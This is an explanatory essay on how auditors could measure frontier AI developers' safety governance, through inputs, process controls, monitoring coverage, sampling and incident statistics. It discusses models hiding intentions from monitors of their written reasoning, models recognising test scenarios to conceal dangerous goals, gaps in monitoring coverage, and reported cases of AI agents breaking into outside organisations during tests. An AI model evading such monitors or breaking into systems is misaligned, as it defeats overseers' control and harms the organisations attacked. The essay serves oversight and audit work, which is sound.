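
A formal power may also fail when somebody uses it. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman and did so, but the staff rebelled, he returned, and several of the directors who had dismissed him stepped down. An auditor who had read only the governing documents would have overestimated the board's control.

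Internal auditors can help check such powers because they work inside the company but report to the board instead of the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, noticed the same neglect of governance as Brundage and colleagues, and found little evidence that any assurance at frontier developers covered compliance with safety frameworks. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must report the results of their own reviews to the board or an equivalent body, but each company decides who conducts them. A company could have an internal audit unit with little capacity or authority, such as three accountants who need a manager's permission to see the release records.

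Employees may know about failures that neither the board nor the internal auditors have seen, but their contracts may stop them from telling an external auditor. Kahn reported in 2024 that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI could take back their vested equity if they broke the agreement or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. But a clause can silence people even if it is never enforced. An auditor would not have found this clause in a public policy, and former employees might have been afraid to mention it in an interview, so auditors need to see the signed agreements. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing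 that the clause exists. An auditor could check that promise in the same way.

### Written promises to pause

Outsiders can examine the written framework more easily than any other input, but companies can rewrite it. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied required safeguards to levels of model capability. The company would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. The second version also had a broad escape clause that, as GovAI explains, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

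Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. It retained narrower promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its own protections are weaker than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Both promises depend on Anthropic's view of what its competitors are doing, which an outside auditor would find hard to check.

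Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels alone, and governments had been slow to act. The company adds in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI mentions another argument for the change, that the old thresholds gave the company an incentive not to admit it had reached them.

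Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely took this view, and that some had stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety commitments. GovAI agreed that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was more binding than it was, but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not keep. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member as preferring flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a pledge to pause is valuable mainly because it binds the company when pausing becomes expensive. Anthropic was not the only company to retreat. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described a third-party review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from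 some safety protocols.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, Scripps News reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The delay is evidence that Anthropic was willing in November, but it does not oblige the company to do the same next year.

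The new policy also replaced some binding promises with public goals, and one of these was easier to audit than the old pledge, which relied on thresholds that the company itself could not measure clearly. Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of bypassing its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. An auditor could check the date and the comparison, but Anthropic set the goal and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

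For any promise to pause, an auditor should record what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has been met, what exceptions apply, and how much notice the company must give before changing it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no notice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, although Gomez and colleagues expect audits of governance to go out of date slowly because governance structures change infrequently. An auditor therefore has to check each decision against the version in force that day.

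### Whether inputs predict results

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for why a company might have all the right structures and still behave badly. They argued that organisations adopt the departments, policies and job titles that outsiders regard as proper, whether or not these help with the work. Looking proper brings money, staff and protection from blame. When the structures get in the way of the work, organisations "decouple" the two by keeping the structures for outsiders to see, leaving their goals vague, and avoiding close inspection of daily work. A school, for example, may check its teachers' credentials carefully but rarely watch them teach.

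Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Developer N's managers may believe in the safety committee they created, and the committee may review every model in good faith, while the launch date depends on a meeting that no committee member attends. The theory also implies that an input becomes weaker evidence once outsiders expect it. Regulators, customers and journalists now expect a frontier developer to have a safety framework, so a company has reasons unrelated to safety to publish one. An auditor might learn more from seeing a company readily hand over its committee's charter but resist showing its release records.

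Meyer and Rowan explain how structure and practice can differ, but not how often they do. In *Rating the Ratings*, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008) provide some data from another field, testing whether commercial ratings of American companies' governance predicted later trouble. Most of these ratings relied heavily on inputs such as board independence, takeover defences and executive pay. The researchers took the ratings available from four firms on 31 December 2005, each covering between 1,565 and 6,714 companies. They then checked which companies had to correct their published accounts, which faced class-action lawsuits over the next two years, and how well each performed financially. About 6 per cent of the companies corrected their accounts, and about 3.5 per cent were sued.

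The four ratings barely agreed with each other. One pair had a correlation of 0.48, but every other pair's was below 0.08. The rating from Institutional Shareholder Services, perhaps the best known, had almost no predictive value. Companies it rated more highly were sued more often, though this link disappeared once the researchers allowed for company size and share price behaviour.

The rating from GovernanceMetrics International did best at predicting corrected accounts, but the gain was small. Of 1,489 companies with enough data, 108 corrected their accounts. A statistical model that used only financial information flagged 98 companies, 11 of them correctly. With the rating added, the model flagged 240 companies, 28 of them correctly. The rating therefore added 17 correct flags and 125 false alarms, and the share of flags that were correct rose only from 11.2 to 11.7 per cent.

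A rating by Audit Integrity was a partial exception. Companies with higher scores had fewer corrections, fewer lawsuits and better financial returns. The rating draws mainly on patterns in a company's accounts, which reflect what managers did, so its relative success fits the idea that practice predicts outcomes better than structure does, but one rating is not much evidence for that.

Daines and colleagues judged the ratings on the same companies they had used to fit their models, which makes the ratings look better than they would on new companies. Errors in the ratings may also have hidden a real effect of governance, and the researchers do not conclude that governance is unimportant. The version of the study published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) again found that the ratings fell short of the rating firms' claims. In Gwynne's *Rating the Raters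 of Corporate Governance*, Gow advised the firms' clients not to pay for the ratings.

The study was about false accounts, which are very different from stolen model weights, so it can't show how well inputs predict safety at an AI developer. Nobody could run the same test on AI developers yet, because only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks. But the study's findings put the burden of proof on anyone who offers a list of governance structures as evidence of safety.

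### When a missing input is informative

The best argument for input indicators is that some inputs are necessary, though not sufficient. A developer can't reliably hold back dangerous models if nobody has the authority to do so. An auditor therefore learns much more from finding that nobody has this authority than from finding that somebody does.

Suppose half of all developers manage safety well, and 95 per cent of these have someone independent of the product team who can stop a release. Suppose also that 70 per cent of the developers that manage safety badly have such a person, because outsiders expect it. If an auditor finds such a person at a company, the chance that the company manages safety well rises only from 50 to about 58 per cent. If the auditor finds that there is no such person, the chance falls to about 14 per cent.

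This asymmetry holds only for inputs that nearly every well-run company has. Neither a safety share of at least 8 per cent nor a written pledge to pause qualifies. A small, skilled team with real authority might do better than a large one without it, and Anthropic slowed down without a pledge. The auditor should look for the function rather than the title, because a company without a "safety committee" may give the same power to a single officer. If a law made every company appoint an official with a veto, having one would no longer distinguish good companies from bad ones, and the auditor would have to look at how the official used the veto.

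The most useful input question for Developer N is therefore who could have stopped last year's six releases against the chief executive's wishes. If nobody could, the 160 safety staff do not make up for it. If the company names someone, the auditor still needs to find out whether that person examined the evidence for each release and what happened the last time they objected.

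## Measuring processes: whether the controls are carried out

Suppose Developer N's charter lets the head of safety refuse any release. Last year the head of safety approved all six releases, perhaps after reading every test result, or perhaps by signing forms that arrived an hour before launch. The charter is the same in either case, so the auditor has to examine how each decision was made.

### Design and operation

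A control is a procedure that should prevent a problem or catch it in time. It is well designed if following it as written would keep the risk acceptably low, and it operates effectively if staff do follow it as written. Gomez and colleagues expect internal auditors to evaluate both, and illustrate the difference with Equifax, an American credit bureau. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures, but in 2017 hackers broke in through known vulnerabilities that it had left unpatched.

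Auditors have four main ways to test a control, besides asking people about it. One such control is a rule that nobody may approve a release until testers have checked the final version of the model for dangerous capabilities.

In a walk-through, the auditor follows one release from start to finish and notes each step and who did it. This is a good way to test the design of the controls, and might show, for instance, that nobody confirms which version the testers used. But one release is weak evidence about the other five. Inspecting records covers many more releases with little effort, since the auditor only has to compare the dates on test reports with the dates on approvals, though a record doesn't prove that the work was done. The auditor can also observe a release meeting, but people may behave better than usual because an auditor is in the room.

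The strongest evidence usually comes from re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the control independently. For example, the auditor could rerun some of the tests or recalculate the score from the model's raw answers. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the digital fingerprints of the model the company evaluated and the model it deployed. If they differ, the company released a different model from the one it tested.

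An auditor of Developer N should also test whether its controls worked throughout the year. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, the auditor gives an opinion on whether those controls are effective as of year-end. That would be too narrow for AI releases, because a control that works in December cannot undo the release of a dangerous model in March.

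### Six process indicators

The definitions below are one workable set. Each needs a stated period, and the auditor should fix the definitions before seeing the data.

| Indicator | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations finished in time | Releases whose required evaluations all finished before the decision ÷ all releases | "Finished" may mean that a test ran, though nobody had analysed the results |
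| Monitoring coverage | Internal model sessions that a monitor checked ÷ all internal model sessions | The unmonitored sessions may be the riskiest |
| Time to human review | Median hours from a flagged event to the moment a person opens it | The median ignores how long the slowest cases take |
| Override rate | Decisions that went ahead over a safety objection ÷ decisions to which safety staff objected | Staff may have stopped objecting |
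| Overdue corrective actions | Open actions past their original due date ÷ all open actions | Managers may close actions without fixing anything |
| Retesting after changes | Significant changes followed by a repeat of the affected tests before use ÷ all significant changes | Somebody decides which changes count as significant |

The override rate can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Suppose safety staff objected to 10 of Developer N's 240 gate decisions in a year, and managers overrode 6 of those objections. Managers overrode staff in 2.5 per cent of all decisions, but in 60 per cent of the decisions staff objected to. The second rate is more informative because managers can override objections only when staff raise them. If staff never objected, that rate is undefined, and the auditor should find out why nobody objected. A useful companion test, proposed by Gomez and colleagues,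 is to look for documented cases where the safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision.

Coverage has a similar problem. If Developer N monitors all of its 900,000 ordinary chat sessions but none of the 100,000 sessions in which a model can change the company's code, coverage is 90 per cent overall but zero for the sessions in which a model could do the most damage. The auditor should report coverage separately for each level of permission.

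The median review time can hide neglected cases. Suppose people review 60 of 100 flagged events within two hours and never open the other 40. The median is still no more than two hours, even if the auditor counts the unopened events as infinitely late. Also reporting the share of flags that nobody opened within a day exposes the problem. When an indicator covers very few cases, such as whether evaluations were finished before each of 6 releases, "5 of 6" is less misleading than "83 per cent".

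### How many records an auditor needs to check

Some controls leave dates that a script can check for every case. Checking others requires somebody to read the file, for example to see whether the approver answered a tester's objection. An auditor who can't read every file can draw a random sample and calculate what conclusions it supports.

Suppose the true exception rate is 5 per cent. The chance that one randomly drawn record is clean is then 0.95, and the chance that *n* records are all clean is about 0.95ⁿ. For 58 records this is 0.051, and for 59 it is 0.0485. So if an auditor draws 59 records and finds no exceptions, either the rate is below 5 per cent or the auditor has seen something that would happen less than one time in twenty. Auditors describe this as 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent. (It is not a 95 per cent probability that the company is complying,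 which would also depend on what the auditor believed beforehand.)

The formula assumes a very large set of records. Developer N has only 240, so each clean record the auditor draws makes the exceptions easier to find among the rest. A 5 per cent rate would mean 12 exceptions. The chance of missing all 12 in a sample of *n* is the number of ways to choose *n* records from the 228 clean ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *n* from all 240. This is 0.0527 for 51 records and 0.0493 for 52, so 52 are enough. That is only seven fewer than the 59 the formula gives, and an auditor with a million monitoring records to check would still need only 59.

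A single exception weakens the conclusion considerably.

| Exceptions in a sample of 52 | What the auditor can rule out with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 or more exceptions among the 240 decisions (5 per cent) |
| 1 | 20 or more (8.3 per cent) |
| 2 | 26 or more (10.8 per cent) |

To allow one exception and still reach the original conclusion, the auditor needs a sample of 80 and has to choose that rule before starting. If the auditor plans to check 52 records and extend the sample to 80 whenever exactly one exception turns up, the company gets a second chance to pass, and a company with 12 exceptions will pass about 7.7 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

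Fairly good companies will also often fail the zero-exception test. If only 5 of the 240 decisions were exceptions, or about 2 per cent, a sample of 52 would contain at least one 71 per cent of the time. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the rate is above 5 per cent. The auditor should find out what went wrong in each exception, since a signature that arrived six hours late is much less serious than a launch that went ahead despite a refusal.

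A sample of 52 has only a 22 per cent chance of including any particular decision, so it would probably miss a single serious override. Developer N's auditor should therefore examine all six release decisions and sample only the less important gates.

### Decisions that nobody recorded

These calculations cover only the records. Suppose Developer N's engineers also put 20 model versions into internal use after discussing them over chat, with no gate decision. The auditor could read all 240 records, find them all perfect, and report an exception rate of zero, when the true rate would be 20 out of 260, or 7.7 per cent. A larger sample would not help, because those 20 versions are not in the set the auditor is sampling from.

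As with releases that bypass the gate, the auditor should start from evidence held outside the safety team. The auditor draws 59 model versions at random from the server logs and looks for the gate decision behind each one. This works only if the logs still exist. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative audit finding in which a company had deleted key incident data on its normal schedule before investigators could get it. An auditor should ask the company at the start of the year to keep the logs, and should draw the sample personally, since the company could choose only files that show no problems.

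### Pairing a leading and a lagging indicator

Even when records are complete, a high completion rate doesn't show whether the activity works. Pairing leading indicators with lagging ones, which HSE calls "dual assurance", helps auditors assess this. HSE's guide HSG254 explains how to choose each pair.

The order of the steps matters. Managers first write down what success would look like for a control, which HSE calls the desired safety outcome. They then choose a lagging indicator that directly shows whether they are achieving it. Finally, they identify the parts of the control that staff must get right every time, or that tend to deteriorate, and set a leading indicator for each. For maintenance at a chemical plant, the outcome might be that no safety-critical equipment fails from wear. The lagging indicator would be the number of such failures, and one leading indicator would be the percentage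 of that equipment inspected on schedule.

Each leading indicator also has a tolerance, the point at which senior managers must hear about a shortfall. HSE wants the management team to set it, not the person responsible for the activity. The company must follow up every breach, since otherwise there is little point in collecting the figures.

Here is how Developer N might apply the method to the monitoring of models that work inside the company.

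| Step | Developer N's choice |
|---|---|
| Desired safety outcome | A person reviews every seriously unauthorised action by an internal model within 24 hours |
| Lagging indicator | Number of such actions that people discovered later than that, or by some route other than the monitor |
| Leading indicator 1 | Monitoring coverage of sessions with permission to change code; tolerance 98 per cent |
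| Leading indicator 2 | Share of flags that a person reviews within 24 hours; tolerance 95 per cent |
| Leading indicator 3 | Share of planted unauthorised actions that the monitor flags; tolerance 90 per cent |

The pair is most informative when its two indicators conflict. Suppose coverage is 99 per cent and people review 97 per cent of flags on time, but engineers happen to find three unauthorised actions that the monitor missed. HSE would conclude that the control is probably ineffective or, in its words, that the company is "doing the wrong thing". Perhaps the monitor checks for stolen passwords, while the models are disabling tests.

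Suppose instead that coverage is only 60 per cent but nobody has discovered any late or missed cases. HSE attributes this pattern to leading indicators that are too far from the part of the control that matters. That explanation is reasonable for a chemical plant, where a failed pump tends to get noticed. It is less safe for an AI developer, because an unauthorised action in an unmonitored session may leave no visible damage, so a count of zero missed cases may only mean that nobody looked. The third leading indicator matters here because the company knows how many actions it planted and can count the misses.

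The method makes companies harder to compare. Whewell (2012), giving an offshore regulator's view at an American public hearing, argued that indicators for major accidents must be based on each company's own systems, risks and controls. Two developers with different safeguards may therefore have few process indicators in common.

### Reviewing a whole safety framework

A company's safety framework contains dozens of promises, and somebody has to turn them into controls before an auditor can test them. Homewood and colleagues propose a way to do this in third-party compliance reviews. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews when they wrote in May 2025.

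Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess a framework. A reviewer can grade each promise as it stands, which is cheap but leaves much to interpretation. A reviewer can also rate each process on a maturity scale from "reactive" to "optimized" and check whether it reaches a target level, though Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review. The third way is a control framework, which they prefer for more ambitious compliance reviews. The company, or a firm it hires, states an objective for each promise and lists the controls that support it. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls for each objective.

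In one example, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after deployment. The five controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each control as implemented or not.

A yes-or-no mark is easy to understand, but it can hide the difference between having a control and carrying it out. "Maintain an incident escalation protocol" could earn a yes because the document exists, even if the engineer on call has never opened it. The quarterly review is a better item because the auditor can look for four dated reviews and see what changed after each one. An auditor using this rubric would do well to give two marks instead, one for whether the control exists and one for how often staff carried it out when they should have.

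Some promises are worded so that no evidence could show they were broken. Homewood and colleagues quote an Anthropic commitment that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. They suggest rewriting such promises in if-then form, so that a stated condition triggers the consultation, and having reviewers list the promises that need rewriting.

What a review can find depends on the evidence it uses. Homewood and colleagues distinguish structural evidence (organisation charts, board minutes), procedural evidence (internal reports, approval emails), operational evidence (staff interviews, walk-throughs) and technical evidence (system logs, tests of live systems). Their "minimalist" review uses only structural evidence. An auditor would learn a good deal about inputs from it but very little about whether anyone carries out the controls, and Homewood and colleagues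 acknowledge that its findings would give limited assurance of compliance. The "more ambitious" version adds procedural evidence and staff interviews, and the "comprehensive" version includes all four kinds. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version in a first review.

Employees may hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching their confidentiality agreements, or own shares that would lose value if the review went badly. Auditors can reduce this problem somewhat by interviewing employees privately, surveying them anonymously, and checking what they say against system logs.

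### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports show how much an outside reviewer can check in practice. In these reports, Anthropic estimates the risk that misaligned actions by its models will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and explains which safeguards keep that risk low.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report, other internal documents, and answers in writing and in calls. METR also asked the company to complete a checklist of assumptions that the report's conclusion depended on. One assumption concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave its intentions out. Anthropic first answered that the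 amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

A specific follow-up question corrected a mistaken answer. This is encouraging, but it also shows how little an auditor can rely on a company's first reply. METR tried to test the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By publication it had interviewed one, who did not substantially contradict the company. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used for its newer models had increased. It agreed that the sabotage risk was very low, but advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing.

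METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, contains several facts that an auditor would recognise as process indicators. For example, monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covered 10 per cent of use, and METR recommended moving closer to 100 per cent. If the monitored sessions are a random tenth, a single misaligned action has a 90 per cent chance of going unchecked. Such an action would have to occur in 22 separate sessions for there to be a 90 per cent chance that at least one of them was monitored.

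Anthropic had also scanned its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards, for incentives to seek power. The scan failed to run on 4 per cent of them. Anthropic told METR this privately and said that staff had done a basic check of the missed environments, which substantially reduced METR's concern. Companies should handle exceptions roughly this way, by counting them and finding out whether they mattered.

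Anthropic based its judgement that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's job mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the final count, none of them thought the model could be made to do the job within three months. In the original survey, 3 had said this was likely and 2 had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. An auditor who saw only the final count would have missed this, so it is worth asking for the first version of any figure that a company has revised.

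METR again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its evidence from inside Anthropic consisted of documents and private correspondence. METR doesn't describe drawing its own sample of monitoring logs or trying to get a harmful action past the monitor. It did recommend that Anthropic attack its own review processes, including the monitoring, the scans and the human review of code changes. METR's work was therefore a strong test of whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but a much weaker test of whether the controls operated as Anthropic described.

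### Following an inadequate procedure faithfully

The main objection to process indicators, as to any compliance review, is that the procedure itself may be poor. Developer N might run every required test before every release, but use a list of harmful requests that attackers stopped using two years ago. Its exception rate would be zero even though the tests had lost most of their safety benefit.

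METR's disagreements with Anthropic were mostly of this sort. Anthropic had run its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations meant to reveal dangerous goals in the model. METR doubted how much the assessment could reveal, because the model may recognise artificial scenarios and behave well in them. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and perfect records of every test would not have settled those doubts.

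The auditor can answer the objection only by giving separate conclusions on design and operation. For Developer N these might read: "We found no exceptions in 52 randomly drawn gate decisions, so we are 95 per cent confident that staff skipped the required steps in fewer than 5 per cent of recorded decisions. We consider the required tests inadequate because they omit current methods of attack." The insurer then knows that Developer N follows its rules and needs better ones. If the tests were adequate but staff often skipped them, new tests would achieve little until managers stopped the skipping.

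Reporting separate conclusions on design and operation doesn't make the design easier to judge. The auditor can calculate a confidence level for the conclusion on operation, but the conclusion on design depends on expert judgement, and two competent experts may disagree. Readers may remember the 95 per cent and apply it to the company's safety as a whole, so the auditor should state who judged the design, what evidence they used and how confident they were.

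## Measuring outcomes: incidents, near misses and test results

An auditor who doubts whether Developer N's tests are adequate can look at what happened after its models passed them. If released models later helped with serious cyberattacks, the tests missed something, however carefully staff ran them. But the worst outcomes are rare, and companies notice and record only some of the others.

### What counts as an outcome

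Suppose an intruder tries to steal model weights from Developer N. If the intruder copies the weights and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the outcome is harm. If the intruder copies them but nobody knows of any misuse, the theft is still a serious incident, because the developer can't get the copy back. If the login controls fail but a limit on outbound transfers stops the copying, the attempt is a near miss, and the failed login controls are a safeguard failure. If the intruder was a tester the developer had hired, the same failure is only a test result.

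The auditor should count each event once, at its highest severity, and keep a separate tally of which safeguards failed. Otherwise a company could report one theft as an incident, a near miss and two safeguard failures, and nobody could compare its total with another company's.

### Severity tiers in the oil industry

The oil industry has a well-developed system for sorting such events. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a review by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, reports that the board recommended indicators for major accidents after the Texas City explosion, and that the American Petroleum Institute then released a standard called RP 754 in 2010. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers, the first two suitable for national public reporting and the other two for use inside each plant.

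Tiers 1 and 2 count unplanned releases of material from the tanks, pipes and other equipment meant to hold it. Under the American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), a release is Tier 1 if, for example, it injures a worker badly enough to miss a day's work, puts an outsider in hospital, or causes at least $100,000 of fire damage. A less serious recordable injury or $2,500 of fire damage makes it Tier 2. A large enough release also counts even if it harms nobody. For flammable gas outdoors, the threshold is 500 kg in an hour for Tier 1 and 50 kg for Tier 2. For the most toxic materials, the thresholds are 5 kg and 0.5 kg. An AI standard should likewise count dangerous events even when they harm nobody.

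To compare plants of different sizes, the standard divides the count by exposure:

Tier 1 rate = Tier 1 events ÷ total work hours × 200,000

Keim, testifying for the American Petroleum Institute, explained that 100 workers work about 200,000 hours in a year. A refinery with 1,000 workers and three Tier 1 events in a year would therefore have a rate of 0.3. The institute chose work hours because companies already had the data, the hours bore some relation to harm, and the measure suited many kinds of plant. The rate excludes hours spent on major construction projects, which could distort it.

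### A comparable ladder for AI

The table lists proposed equivalent tiers for an AI developer. The dollar thresholds are illustrative, and an event belongs in the first two tiers only if the developer's model or security failure contributed to it.

| Tier | Under RP 754 | For an AI developer | Who sees the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the greatest consequences | A death or hospital admission; at least $1 million of damage; theft of a frontier model's weights; a model breaking into another organisation's systems | The public |
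| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Damage of $10,000 to $1 million; an intruder reaching the weights without copying them; a seriously unauthorised action by a model inside the company | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Other near misses and safeguard failures, such as a filter missing a dangerous request that the model then refuses | The auditor |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Late tests, overdue fixes and other process failures | The auditor |

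Work hours would be a poor denominator here because a developer can serve ten times as many users without hiring anyone. The right measure of exposure depends on the hazard. For misuse by customers, it might be the number of requests. For unauthorised actions, it might be agent-hours, the hours in which models act without a person approving each step. For theft, it might be the number of places that store the weights, multiplied by the number of months they store them.

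The choice of denominator could change how to interpret Developer N's fall from 8 serious incidents to 4. Suppose all 12 incidents were unauthorised actions by models working inside the company. If agent-hours rose from 1 million to 4 million, the rate fell from 8 incidents per million agent-hours to 1. If agent-hours fell to 500,000, the rate stayed at 8.

The auditor should report the number of incidents as well as the rate, because the public bears the total risk. A company that halves its rate of harm while increasing use tenfold causes five times as much harm.

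### What a few events can show

A few years without a catastrophe put only a loose upper bound on the rate at which a developer causes them. Suppose catastrophes occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of having none in *T* years is then e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5 per cent when λ*T* is about 3. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1 a year takes about 30 catastrophe-free years, and lowering it to 0.001 a year takes about 3,000.

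Pooling companies' records adds less information than the larger total suggests. Ten developers with three incident-free years each have 30 such years between them, which puts an upper limit of about 0.1 incidents per developer per year on their average rate. But one careless developer could have a rate well above that average. The models of three years ago were also much weaker, so their record may be a poor guide to the next one.

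Developer N's serious incidents are more frequent, but still too few to show a trend. If the true rate was the same in both years, each of the 12 incidents was equally likely to occur in either year. The chance that 4 or fewer would occur last year is then 794 ÷ 4,096, or about one in five. Last year's count would have had to drop to 1 for the chance to be below the conventional 5 per cent, since a drop to 2 gives 5.5 per cent.

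The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the true rate runs from an 89 per cent fall to an 87 per cent rise.

Near misses are useful partly because they outnumber incidents. If Developer N's near misses had fallen from 80 to 40 with no real change in the underlying rate, the chance of a fall that large would be only about 1 in 5,000. This calculation assumes that events are independent, though, and one badly configured system may cause a dozen near misses in an afternoon. The auditor should group events with a common cause before doing the calculation.

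### What the incident log leaves out

All these calculations treat the log as complete. In practice, an incident enters the log only if somebody notices it and then reports it:

Recorded incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of reporting

Suppose one developer has 20 incidents, detects 90 per cent of them and reports 90 per cent of those it detects, so it records about 16. Another has 40 incidents, detects 30 per cent and reports half of those, so it records 6. The second developer looks much safer despite having twice as many incidents. A drop in detection or reporting could also explain Developer N's fall from 8 to 4 logged incidents. If 10 incidents occurred each year, the log would show this fall when the share logged dropped from 80 to 40 per cent.

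CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives an example of both kinds of loss. Before the 2005 explosion, eight incidents had involved the vent system that later released the fuel. Three were not in any BP database, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the startups over the previous five years, liquid in the tower that overflowed had also risen above the range of the tower's gauge. The computer system stored the readings, but operators did not report the problem and managers did not review the readings. A business plan written before the explosion had warned that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences".

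Managers were watching the injury rate instead. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that contract workers had just come back from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record when the explosion killed 15 people. CSB found that the federal workplace regulator had also focused on injury rates, and that targeting sites with high rates had drawn its attention away from rarer catastrophic accidents.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from cooling water leaking through a cracked nozzle had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressurised water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's performance indicators for the plant had been green, the best rating. One of them measured cooling water leaks, but it tracked only the amount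 of water escaping, which was well below the limit, and not the damage to the steel. A better clue was that rust and boric acid kept clogging the filters of air monitors inside the building, so staff had to replace them unusually often. An AI developer that monitors only the total volume of data leaving its network could similarly miss a slow theft of model weights.

Auditors can partly correct for missing incidents. They can estimate the chance of detection from planted events, like the unauthorised actions in Developer N's monitoring tests, and the total number of incidents by comparing two separate sources. Suppose the monitor flags 30 unauthorised actions and engineers independently report 20, of which 10 are on both lists. The monitor caught half of the engineers' cases. If it catches half of all cases, there were about 60, although the two lists together contain only 40. The true number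 will be higher if both sources tend to miss the same well-hidden actions.

The formula also means that a rise in recorded incidents may be a good sign. A company that installs better monitoring or stops punishing people for raising concerns will probably record more incidents at first, and penalising it for the increase would discourage reporting. An auditor should be more suspicious of a log with several serious incidents and no near misses, since near misses should be more common.

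### Incidents that come to light late

An incident may also reach the log long after it happened. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

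Anthropic took longer to disclose its incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An audit of Anthropic covering the period from January to June would have missed them if it had relied on public disclosures and closed on 30 June.

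Insurers call such cases "incurred but not reported" and add an estimate for them to their accounts. If a developer has 12 incidents a year at a steady rate and discovers each one four months later, a count on 31 December will include only about 8 of that year's incidents. Developer N's figure for two years ago includes an extra year of discoveries, so the auditor should compare the number of each year's incidents known at the end of that year. This requires three dates for every incident: when it happened, when the company discovered it, and when it told outsiders.

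Laws now require developers to report some incidents, but their definitions and deadlines differ.

| Rule | What a developer has to report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
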